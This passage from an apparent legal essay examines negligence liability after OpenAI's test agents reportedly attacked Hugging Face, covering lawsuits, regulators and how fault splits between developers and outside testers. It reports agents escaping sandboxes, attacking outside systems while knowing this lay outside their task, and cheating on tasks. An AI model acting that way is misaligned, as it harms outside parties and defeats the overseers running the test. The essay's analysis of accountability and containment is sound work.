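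The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had already sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) says the complaint relies on AB 316's bar on the autonomy defence. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission, and removing the autonomy defence does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew. Ayres and Balkin want to close this gap by replacing intention with an objective test. A negligence claim avoids the problem because carelessness doesn't require knowledge.

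Other officials have asked for more than reasonable care. In August, fifteen states told OpenAI to stop such tests until it could show they were safe, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Negligence law doesn't require proof of safety in advance, and it usually leaves a developer free to run a risky test and pay damages if the test turns out to have been careless. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Some lawyers think the research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers internal tests. The ordinary duty of care has no such exemption, so a developer can be liable for injuring outsiders during an experiment, just as it can for injuring them with a product.

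### The problem every laboratory has

In response to California's suit, OpenAI said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

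Other companies appear to have the same problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has described agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents at all the major AI companies.

This is a weak defence to negligence, though. Since *The T.J. Hooper*, American courts have been able to find a whole trade careless. The statement also describes a shared danger rather than a shared precaution. If every laboratory knew that agents escape from tests, OpenAI had more reason to expect an escape.

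OpenAI would do better to show that other careful laboratories contained their tests in the same way and would also have resumed testing two days after a compromise like the one OpenAI found on 5 July. Jaeger's experiments suggest that jurors would give such evidence a lot of weight. It could decide the case under the professional standard that Choi discusses. But outsiders know little about how laboratories run their internal tests, and the competitors who could testify might have to reveal their own accidents.

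METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. Such records would help courts establish what common practice is. They would also make it harder for the next company to say it had no warning.

### When the tester is not the developer

OpenAI trained the models, built the sandbox and ran the test, so it has hardly anyone else to blame, except perhaps the maker of the package software. Responsibility would be more divided if an outside body tested another company's model. Suppose a government institute tests a company's agent with internet access on and safeguards off. The agent submits malicious code to a real software project, and the code damages the computers of the project's users.

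A court would have to divide the fault according to what each organisation controlled, much as IMDA's working group tried to do for Alice's agent. The company controlled the training, but the institute ran the test, so the institute was better placed to notice that the agent could reach real people and to block that access.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they recognised that doing so was outside their task. A tester who knows this cannot rely on instructions alone to protect outsiders and also needs technical limits, such as a closed network or a fake copy of the project.

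What a tester should have known before such an accident depends partly on what the developer disclosed. A developer that hands over a model without its usual safeguards should say how the model behaves without them, including any attempts to deceive people or leave a test environment. If the developer doesn't disclose such attempts, it bears much of the fault for a later attack, but more of the fault falls on a tester who was clearly warned and left the internet connected anyway.
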